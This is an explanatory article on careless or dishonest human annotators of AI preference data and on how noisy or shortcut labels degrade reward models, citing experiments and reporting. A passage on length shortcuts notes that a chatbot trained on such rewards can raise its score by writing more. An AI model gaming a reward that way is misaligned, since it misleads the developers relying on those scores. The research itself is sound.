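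With about 20 people in each group, Cymek could reliably detect only a large drop in effort and may have missed a small one. However, two earlier experiments give the result some support. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked substantially less themselves, but nobody loafed when the results were hidden.

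It is unclear why people loafed when monitoring automation but not when inspecting images, since partners could not see each other's work in the monitoring studies either. Cymek suggests that having other tasks makes loafing more tempting. This may be part of the answer, but the 2022 participants also had other tasks and did not loaf when results were hidden. Another possibility is that a partner is dispensable in monitoring because one diligent person can check nearly every report from an automated system, whereas a single inspector missed more than half of the hidden letters. If so, annotators will loaf mostly on easy pairs.

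People may also become less attentive when a machine has checked the work first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for about 90 minutes. An industrial robot arm moved over trays of boards nearby to give the impression that it was inspecting them. Students in the robot condition saw red marks that they believed came from the robot, while the others saw no marks. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter.

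Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. The two groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area and rated their own effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. If annotators can do the same, the time they spend on an item is a poor measure of how carefully they judge it.

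The evidence that this was social loafing is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Because the robot had marked all 72 earlier defects, students working with it had never found an unmarked one. People who rarely find what they are looking for tend to miss it when it does appear, even when they work alone. An annotator who reviews labels proposed by an accurate AI model could become less observant for the same reason, without any drop in motivation.

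### When several people label the same item

When a company keeps the majority choice of several annotators, one person's mistake should matter less. The monitoring experiments give reason to doubt that this will work as well as it should, because annotators who know that others are labelling the same pair may each look less closely.

The simple model of effort can show how much this would matter. Suppose one annotator judges every pair with care (η = 1), but three annotators who know about the overlap each judge only 75% of pairs with care and flip a coin for the rest. The table gives the chance that the company ends up with answer A on a hard pair, where 73% of careful annotators would choose A, and on an easy pair, where 98% would.

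| Labels collected | Hard pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| One careful annotator | 73% | 98% |
| Majority of three careful annotators | 82% | 99.9% |
| Majority of three annotators with η = 0.75 | 75% | 95% |

On hard pairs, the company would pay three times as much and get an improvement of two percentage points instead of nine. On easy pairs, it would do better with a single careful annotator.

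The 25% drop in effort comes from the monitoring studies and may not apply to annotators. In the image experiment where partners could not see each other's marks, effort did not drop, and the second person was well worth having. The size of the loss may also depend on how many people share the work. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, which assumes that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three would then still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

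Overlap can also make people more careful. When several people label an item, the company can compare their answers. An annotator who expects this has a reason to read closely, like the first inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks. Telling annotators only that others are labelling the same items could therefore have a different effect from telling them that the company will compare individual answers.

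### Crisis mapping in teams of up to 32

Most of these experiments involved pairs of students. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) studied larger groups. They recruited 258 paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. Workers knew the size of their team and could chat and edit each other's reports.

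Workers earned $6 to $15 an hour, depending on how their team performed, and only for the time they were active. They knew the researchers were monitoring their activity. People in the largest teams still put in about 30% less effort than those working alone. They also chose easier work, putting roughly half as much effort into classifying reports of damage and more into dismissing irrelevant tweets, which took one click. Paying for active time evidently did not stop people from avoiding the parts that required thought. Software that records whether an annotator is active could miss the same problem.

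The 30% figure may overstate the loss of motivation. Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long such actions usually took. All teams received the same tweets, so members of large teams had less work each, and one team of 32 ran out of tweets to filter before the hour ended. Reading a colleague's report without changing it would also have added little to the count.

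The largest teams still produced better maps than the same number of people working separately. Mao and colleagues simulated teams by randomly combining the reports of people who had worked alone. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for including real events and leaving out false ones. Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.54, compared with 0.35 for simulated teams in that size range. The simulated teams found more of the real events, but their errors accumulated because nobody could correct anyone else's. Among smaller teams, the simulated ones generally did better than the real ones.

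Annotators who work separately cannot correct each other, so a large labelling pool could lose effort without gaining the benefits of teamwork. The crisis-mapping experiment cannot show how large that loss would be, because people in bigger teams also had more colleagues to talk to and less work left to do. An experiment on annotators could avoid this problem by having everyone judge the same pairs alone for the same pay, and varying only how large they think the pool is and whether they think their labels can be traced to them.

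## Evidence of low effort among paid annotators

Companies that buy preference labels seldom publish how much of the work they reject, or why. Outsiders know about annotators' effort mainly from researchers who ran small jobs on public marketplaces, from a few open datasets, and from workers who talked to reporters or a union. The researchers measured effort carefully, but mostly on tasks other than preference labeling. Few of the workers who label preferences have spoken publicly, and most of those did so anonymously.

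### Careless answers in online piecework

For *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh paid people five cents to read a Wikipedia article, rate its quality and suggest improvements. Fifty-eight workers gave 210 ratings of 14 articles. Nearly half of their suggestions (48.6%) were empty, copied or otherwise useless. Workers finished 30.5% of the tasks in under a minute, which is hardly long enough to read the article.

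The researchers then changed the task so that, before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply a few keywords for its contents. Useless suggestions fell to 2.5%, and the share of tasks finished in under a minute fell to 6.5%. The median time rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes. The ratings also improved, though by less. Their correlation with the ratings of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

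A worker who has had to find an article's references and sections has already looked through it, so an honest rating takes little more effort than an invented one. The new questions may therefore have made people more careful. But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and those hoping to earn five cents for a click may have skipped the longer version. A company could get better labels from its existing annotators if the questions changed people's behaviour, but would have to find other annotators if the questions drove careless people away.

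Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found more support for the second explanation. They studied nine million annotations from three large projects on Mechanical Turk, in which people repeated the same kind of task for weeks or months. Each worker's quality stayed stable, though it should have declined if boredom wore people down. A worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their quality over the long run.

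The researchers also ran an experiment that varied the minimum quality of work they would accept. Workers whose usual work was above the minimum carried on as before, even when they could have done less, and those below it tended to leave rather than improve. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of moral hazard, in which people do as little as the buyer will accept. It also counts against the worry that loafing gets much worse over a long contract.

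Work can be stable but careless. Someone who reads only half the items properly every week has a steady effort rate of 0.5. Many buyers on Mechanical Turk use workers' records of accepted and rejected work to decide whom to admit, so workers there have a reason to protect those records. An annotator who expects to lose the project next week regardless of label quality has less to lose by working carelessly.

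### Workers who use chatbots

Since 2022, workers have been able to save effort by submitting plausible answers written by a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke logs and a classifier trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. With only 44 people, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points from sampling alone.

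Later estimates are similar. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), a larger team including the same three researchers put the figure at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a platform that recruits research participants, and 34% said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended questions. That figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so it is not the share of answers that came from a chatbot.

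All these tasks required people to write something. When annotators only have to choose between two answers, clicking on one is faster than pasting both into a chatbot, so a person who only wanted to save time would click. A chatbot becomes tempting when annotators also have to explain their choice, or when a check might catch a careless click.

### People who contradict themselves

With preference data, researchers can look for people who judge the same thing differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two open datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By that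 measure, annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of those seven paired a more harmful request with a less harmful one, which an attentive annotator should score differently. On the other three pairs, which were rewordings of the same request, about 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

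In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which a person scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be likely "non-attitudes", a survey-research term for answers people give when they have no real opinion. One annotator, for example, scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

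Only four of the 44 cases looked to the researchers like confusion or inattention. In one, the chatbot had repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored this 47 once and 1 another time. But the researchers' sorting depended heavily on what the conversation was about, so they would have counted wildly different scores for "Hello" as a non-attitude even if the annotator had moved the slider at random. Four is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many of the 44 cases involved carelessness.

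Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to think that inattention doesn't fully explain their results. Inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently. The inconsistencies also varied with the wording and type of content, whereas random lapses should not depend on either. Both reasons have some merit, but neither rules out skimming. An annotator can read closely enough to pass an obvious check and still skim a long request. Skimmers are also likely to react to wording, because an alarming phrase may be all they notice.

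Removing the least consistent annotators from the PluriHarms pool changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. That is a large effect for a step that a company might treat as routine data cleaning. But removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close votes, especially when few people judged each request, so inconsistency may account for only part of the 18.6%.

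The flips happened partly because the less consistent half of the annotators were more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a one-sided difference is more than ordinary noise, but careless scoring could also produce it. Scores picked at random from 0 to 100 average 50, so if careful annotators put most of the requests above 50, careless ones will look lenient. The consistency measure can also miss carelessness, because an annotator who gave every request 100 without reading any would count as perfectly consistent.

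Age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency, so a company could not avoid the problem by recruiting people with particular traits. The typical annotator in both datasets was inconsistent on a sizeable share of the near-identical items, so a few low-effort annotators are unlikely to be responsible.

### Disagreement and careless votes

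A company that can't ask people to judge the same item again may look at disagreement between annotators instead. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) studied the causes of such disagreement in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Thirty-three students in a graduate computing course judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset published by Anthropic, with two students judging each item. At different times, each student scored single answers from 1 to 5 and chose between two answers, with ties allowed.

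The lists of pairs that students strongly disputed in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. If the disagreement arose simply because some pairs were hard to judge, students should have disagreed about the same pairs in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the item. A single student's verdicts in the two formats matched on 60% of pairs, hardly more than the 59% on which two students agreed when choosing between two answers.

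Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure somewhat different things. Lapses of attention would leave a similar pattern, because a student is unlikely to lapse on the same item twice. Honest changes of mind would too, and they were quite likely because the researchers deliberately did not define "quality". The students were not paid annotators, and the results can be explained without assuming that any of them slacked.

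In the same study, removing the strongly disputed pairs raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.72 among students who chose between answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But discarding disputes is bound to raise agreement, whether they came from carelessness or from thoughtful people with different priorities, so the increase doesn't show that careless ratings were removed.

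Some of the preference data that companies use comes from unpaid people, such as the visitors to Arena whose votes were used in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined how bad votes could distort rankings on such sites. They distinguished apathetic voters, who have no reason to vote carefully, from adversarial ones, who want to promote a particular model. They found that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were bad.

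The 10% figure was an assumption, and nobody knows the real share. Volunteers gain nothing from voting, whether or not they do it carefully, while paid annotators can gain from careless votes. A bored volunteer can close the page, but a bored annotator who does so stops earning. Apathy might therefore be a bigger problem among paid workers, although volunteers have no job to lose if someone catches them voting carelessly.

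### Contractors dismissed for using AI

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes a job that OpenAI gives to hundreds of contractors. They read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible responses. Contractors could save themselves real work by using a chatbot to write the summary and critique.

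Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said it happened "all the time" and was the quickest way to get thrown off a project. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt from the article on Slashdot (2026).

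Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. Their written instructions forbid AI detectors, which their employer considers unreliable, and any other AI tools, including Grammarly. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and they may not explain their suspicions to the people they suspect, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Typical clues are repetitive words, too many em dashes and work that arrives very quickly. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether the writing looks AI-generated.

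These rules are sensible for catching people who want to hide what they are doing, but they make mistakes hard to correct. Someone who writes fast and likes em dashes could lose the job without learning why. Other contractors may use AI for months and rewrite its output well enough to escape notice. The number of dismissals could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people who broke the rule. Cox's sources did not give a number, and "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 10%.

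A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot against the rules is shirking, because they agreed to supply their own judgment. Labels produced this way can still look careful. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, language models tended to agree with each other more than the human annotators did. If many annotators secretly relied on similar models, their labels might therefore agree unusually well, and a company that rewarded agreement could end up rewarding these annotators instead of removing them.

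One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. In the Collective Effort Model, this means they placed little value on the outcome, which would weaken their motivation even if they believed good labels mattered a great deal to OpenAI.

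### Random choices, sabotage and spam

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and who said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately choose the worst response. The contractor was not sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating results too.

The random choices are a clear case of shirking. The contractor made no effort on those items, the company paid anyway, and each choice looked like any other label. The contractor's belief that hundreds of others would make up for it is close to what psychologists call dispensability.

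The contractor said that they chose the worst answer as deliberate sabotage. They had also felt guilty about the work when they started. More pay or a more interesting task might persuade a bored annotator to read, but it would do little to stop someone who reads carefully in order to do harm. A company that measured only attention would rate that person highly.

The doubt about making a difference also fits the random choices better than the sabotage. Someone who thinks one label changes nothing has a good excuse not to read, but no good reason to search for the worst answer. Perhaps the contractor thought sabotage had a small chance of working, or found it satisfying. Cox doesn't report how often the contractor chose at random or sabotaged, so it's unclear how much of their output was careless and how much was hostile.

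An earlier episode at Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, involved many more people. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine describe a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to supply specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning, and many of the spammers still got paid.

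Gibberish is good evidence of shirking, since no honest specialist produces it by accident. Incorrect information is weaker evidence, because it may come from a lack of skill. The payments are perhaps the most revealing detail, because gibberish is far easier to recognise than a careless choice between two decent answers. A vendor that paid for gibberish probably also paid for many careless choices.

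### Time limits, unclear standards and a race for tasks

Workers tend to explain poor labels differently. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Some respondents train chatbots, while others rate search results or moderate content. Median pay was $15 an hour.

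About 69% of the respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. A worker who took ten minutes to be careful would still be paid for only five, so a $15 hourly rate would fall to $7.50. On some projects, a task that runs over its maximum time expires, and the worker gets nothing.

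An annotator who works hard for the five minutes allowed and then guesses has not shirked, because the company paid for a five-minute judgment, even if it hoped for a better one. Yet the label may be no more accurate than one from somebody who spent the same five minutes looking at their phone. A longer time limit would help the annotator who worked hard, but appeals to conscience would not.

The survey also suggests that even workers who have enough time may not know what is expected of them. Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Half found the standards somewhat unclear, and 36% found them very unclear. Only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work, though a single worker's guess is weak evidence.

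Unclear standards could also reduce effort, as the lack of a standard did in Harkins and Jackson's experiment. An annotator whose work is rejected without explanation may conclude that quality has little to do with it. Nearly a third of the respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, which gives annotators a strong incentive to avoid suspension. But if they don't know what triggers it, the safest response may be to work fast and do what everyone else seems to be doing.

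Google made one such problem worse when it changed its instructions in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It had encouraged raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but now told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows this rule conscientiously will sometimes approve an answer whose main error is in the part they did not understand.

The survey's organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, where people with complaints are probably easier to find, and a union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. Workers may also prefer to blame careless labels on deadlines. But many people can confirm a job's time limits and pay rules, and independent reporting describes similar pressures.

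For *You Could Be Next*, the English original of the 凤凰网 feature about Katya, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. Nearly all said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as projects went on. One retail expert at Mercor had to write requests that a chatbot could not handle. The target time for each request fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot what requests they could not handle, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

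She broke the rules and hid it, so this was shirking. But Dzieza presents it as a response to the shorter deadline, and the company might have got honest work by allowing the original eight hours. Other workers responded to the same pressure by secretly doing extra work. Chris, a former television producer, turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions so that the time would not count against him, and kept working unpaid when a task took too long. The company's records would show him finishing quickly, and reviewers who treat fast work as a sign of cheating could wrongly conclude that workers like him had made little effort.

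Katya's second project gave annotators another reason to hurry. Everybody rushed to claim new tasks before they ran out. If 200 people share 1,000 tasks and all work at the same speed, each gets five. Someone who works twice as fast as the rest gets about ten, and someone who stops to think gets fewer. Here the group affects effort through competition for a shared supply of work, not because anyone expects their low effort to go unnoticed. This competition pushes people to complete more items with less thought for each, whereas participants in loafing experiments usually did less overall.

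Data companies told Dzieza that monitoring software lets them track hours accurately and stop people from cheating. Without any time limit, a worker on hourly pay could bill for an afternoon of doing nothing. But companies could do more to distinguish shirking from a lack of time. The limit is probably too short if annotators make most of their mistakes on long items and use all the time allowed, but it isn't the problem if they finish five-minute tasks in thirty seconds and get them wrong. These patterns are only clues, because a person can spend five minutes on an item without concentrating, or do some of the reading off the clock.

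### How common shirking is

None of these sources gives a rate of shirking for any company's training data, and a company could not easily calculate one from its labels. Two annotators might agree on only 60% of the pairs they both judge because they read every pair carefully but have different tastes. They would also agree on about 60% if each read only 45% of the pairs and flipped a coin for the rest, assuming careful people would all choose the same answer. Any effort rate between 45% and 100% could produce the same agreement, depending on how much careful people disagree.

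Reports from inside the industry can't show how common low effort is, because outlets such as 404 Media hear about the worst projects and the most blatant cheating, not about teams that read everything properly. A vendor could provide much better evidence from its own dismissals, rejected batches and timing records, but it would have to admit to its customers how much bad work it had sold them.

It is even harder to show that pooling caused the low effort. The contractors in these reports had individual accounts, individual pay and often a reviewer checking their work, and none of the sources compares them with similar people whose labels were not pooled. Cox's frank contractor did mention the hundreds of other raters, but also disliked the work enough to sabotage it. The other raters may have been a reason for clicking at random, or only an excuse the contractor thought of when a reporter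 asked. The same person might have clicked just as carelessly if they had been a company's only annotator.

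## What low-effort labels do to a reward model

Nobody outside the data companies knows what share of preference labels are careless, but researchers can work out what a given share would do to a reward model. Several have also corrupted labels on purpose and trained models on them. Both approaches suggest that random carelessness does limited harm unless most of the pool is careless. Far fewer careless labels can do serious harm if they all err in the same direction.

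### Coin flips make small differences harder to find

Suppose that 60% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B (p = 0.6). In the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, an effort rate of η = 0.7 lowers A's expected share of the labels to 57%. A's lead over an even split, η(p − ½), falls from ten percentage points to seven, so the company needs more labels to be sure that the lead isn't luck.

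With n labels, chance typically moves A's share by about 1/(2√n) in either direction. Certainty about the winner depends on how large the lead is compared with this chance variation:

lead ÷ chance variation = η(p − ½) × 2√n

If η falls, √n has to grow by a factor of 1/η to keep this figure the same, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/η². At η = 0.7, the company needs about twice as many labels. For the pair above, a 95% chance that the majority will choose A takes 65 careful labels, or about 135 labels at η = 0.7.

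The company can't identify the careless labels, so these coin flips stay in the pool and add random variation. If it could throw them out, it would need to buy only 1.43 times as many labels (1/0.7) as if every label were careful. At the $1.30 a label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, reaching a given level of certainty with a pool where η = 0.7 costs as much as reaching it with only careful labels at $2.65 each.

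Buying more labels makes the company more certain which answer is ahead, but it does not restore the size of the lead. The table shows the shares at η = 0.6 and the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to each.

| Careful annotators who choose A | All labels for A at η = 0.6 | Reward gap if everyone is careful | Reward gap at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
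| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The closest pair keeps 60% of its gap, while the clearest keeps only 29%. At this effort rate, half of the coin flips go to B, so A's expected share cannot exceed 80% and no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the company could easily compensate by weakening the penalty that developers usually apply when a model drifts too far from the original chatbot. Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. Suppose careful annotators reject a dull answer 75% of the time and an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia 99% of the time, each against the same good answer. With careful labels, the dangerous answer scores about four times as far below the good one as the dull answer does. At η = 0.6, it scores only about twice as far below.

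This problem comes from annotators who don't look at the responses at all. When annotators skim instead, the gap they see between two responses shrinks by the same proportion for every pair. A company whose annotators skim everything might therefore get a better reward model than one whose annotators read some pairs closely and label the rest without reading them.

### When effort varies from pair to pair

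Labels chosen by coin flip never change which answer is expected to win a given pair, as long as η is above zero. But they can change how a reward model ranks several answers if annotators read some pairs more carefully than others.

Suppose answers A and C are long and B is short. Careful annotators choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 73% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, so A is the best of the three. But if annotators read every pair that includes the short answer and only one in five pairs of long answers (η = 0.2), A's share against C falls to about 55%. A then wins 55% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 57% (the average of 45% and 69%).

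The reward model has to give each answer a single score that fits all its comparisons. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the answers by their overall share of wins. It therefore puts B first, although most annotators chose A over B.

In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result about "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's labels but does not appear in the training data. An annotator's effort is one example. They showed that standard preference learning combines labels from different hidden contexts in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. These scores can be very different from the average value people place on each answer.

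### Shortcuts can outvote careful readers

Now suppose that careless annotators always pick the longer answer instead of flipping a coin, and that careful annotators pick it 30% of the time. The expected share of labels for the longer answer is

0.3η + 1 × (1 − η) = 1 − 0.7η

The longer answer wins the majority of labels when 1 − 0.7η > ½, or η is below about 0.71. At η = 0.6, it gets 58% of them, even though 70% of careful readers reject it.

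More annotators make this worse, because the better answer can win only by luck and extra labels average the luck out. With 11 annotators at η = 0.6, the longer answer has a 71% chance of winning the majority. With 101 annotators the chance is about 95%, and with 1,001 it is almost certain.

The threshold depends on how often careful readers choose the longer answer. If that share is q, the longer answer wins once the effort rate η falls below 0.5/(1 − q). When q is 10%, the majority flips below an effort rate of 0.56. When q is 45%, it flips below 0.91, so annotators who skip careful reading on one pair in ten can decide the result. Close pairs also take the most effort to judge, so annotators may be especially tempted to use a shortcut on them.

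In a real dataset, the longer answer is often the better one, so the shortcut often gives the right label. The reward model learns from both kinds of pair, so it would probably learn to give higher scores for quality and extra points for length. When the company then trains a chatbot on those scores, the chatbot can get a higher score by writing more.

Some shortcuts are easy to neutralise. If the platform shuffles the two answers at random, an annotator who always clicks on the left one is effectively choosing at random. Shuffling doesn't neutralise the habit of picking the longer answer, though a company could ask people to compare answers of similar length.

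### Training on deliberately spoiled labels

The calculations so far treat each pair or small set of answers separately. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, so it could be more or less robust than those calculations suggest. Most experiments test this by reversing a share ε of the labels. Since a coin flip matches the careful choice half the time, an effort rate of η corresponds to reversing (1 − η)/2 of the careful labels at random.

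| Labels reversed (ε) | Equivalent effort rate (η) | Labels needed, compared with full effort (1/η²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They used those scores to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, corrupted some of the labels, and trained a smaller language model directly on the labeled pairs. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

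When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse.

This suggests that a pool could lose more than half its effort before the damage became severe. But Gao and colleagues started from perfectly consistent labels, which real companies don't have. Suppose careful people disagree with the reference answer on 25% of pairs because their tastes differ. At η = 0.4, the share of all labels that disagree with it then rises from 30% to 40%, where the steep decline begins.

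Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more common on close pairs and found about the same harm at the same overall error rate. But all the errors were simulated, and none of the simulations included a shared shortcut.

An experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to the coin-flip model. The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared two answers on a seven-step scale. They replaced ratings with random ones in proportions corresponding to effort rates of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. They then used the RewardBench benchmark to test how often each model gave the better of two answers the higher score.

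| Ratings replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on its harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 73% |
| 25% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% | 55% |
| 100% | 53% | 44% |

Since guessing would score about 50%, the model trained on ratings that were three quarters random kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. On the harder chat questions it kept only about a fifth. Differences of a few points may be chance, because overall accuracy varied between 81% and 85% when the researchers instead moved ratings by a single step, which did no consistent harm.

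Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that accuracy can hide much of the damage. Wu trained 56 reward models on a dataset of 160,800 answer pairs that Anthropic published in 2022, reversing some of the labels for some of the models. For the smaller of two model types, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But reversing only about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. For the larger type, which had two billion parameters, the gap halved when about 33% of the labels were reversed.

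The coin-flip formula similarly predicts that the gap halves at 25% for nearly even pairs and at 15% for pairs on which 95% of annotators agree. The larger model did better than this, perhaps because it could learn more from other pairs. A company that monitored only accuracy could miss a large drop in annotators' effort, so it would learn more by also tracking the gaps.

Wu also tested whether bad labels made a chatbot's answers worse. An open model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels served as judge. Picking with that model raised the judge's score by 0.335 on average, while picking with one trained with half the labels reversed gave no improvement over choosing at random. The first gain is overstated because the judge had helped to choose the answers it scored. The lack of improvement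 with half the labels reversed is more convincing, and agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

Mistakes on close pairs may do more harm than mistakes on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the largest gaps, the smaller reward model ordered 23% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps raised this to 40%, nearly as high as the 44% from reversing half of all the labels at random. This is worrying if people save their effort for easy pairs. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas someone guessing at random would reverse only about half of them, so the experiment is better evidence about shared shortcuts than about random guessing.

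The number of bad labels a model can tolerate also depends on how distinct the two kinds of answer are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama models to prefer statements that showed a given trait, while reversing up to half the labels. The traits included a willingness to make acausal trades (deals with agents one can't communicate with) and a desire to remove safety precautions. In one model's internal representations, statements for and against acausal trades were more than three times as far apart as those about safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades held up under more reversed labels, while accuracy on safety precautions soon began to decline steadily.

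Im and Li proved that, for poorly separated data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring slower-growing terms. Since 1 − 2ε equals η, this is the same 1/η² rule, applied to a model that generalises across many examples. Companies may find the safety result uncomfortable, because a preference that a model represents poorly needs more labels and more care in labelling each one.

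### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

A company that knows roughly how many labels are wrong can correct for them during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Normally the loss L is large when the model considers the recorded label improbable. Their version also subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

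corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. The correct label is recorded 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, or 1. The wrong label's average weight is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33, or 0. On average, the model therefore learns as if every label were correct, and the gaps no longer shrink unevenly.

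The correction makes the scores right on average, but the coin flips still make them less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that even with the correction, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data.

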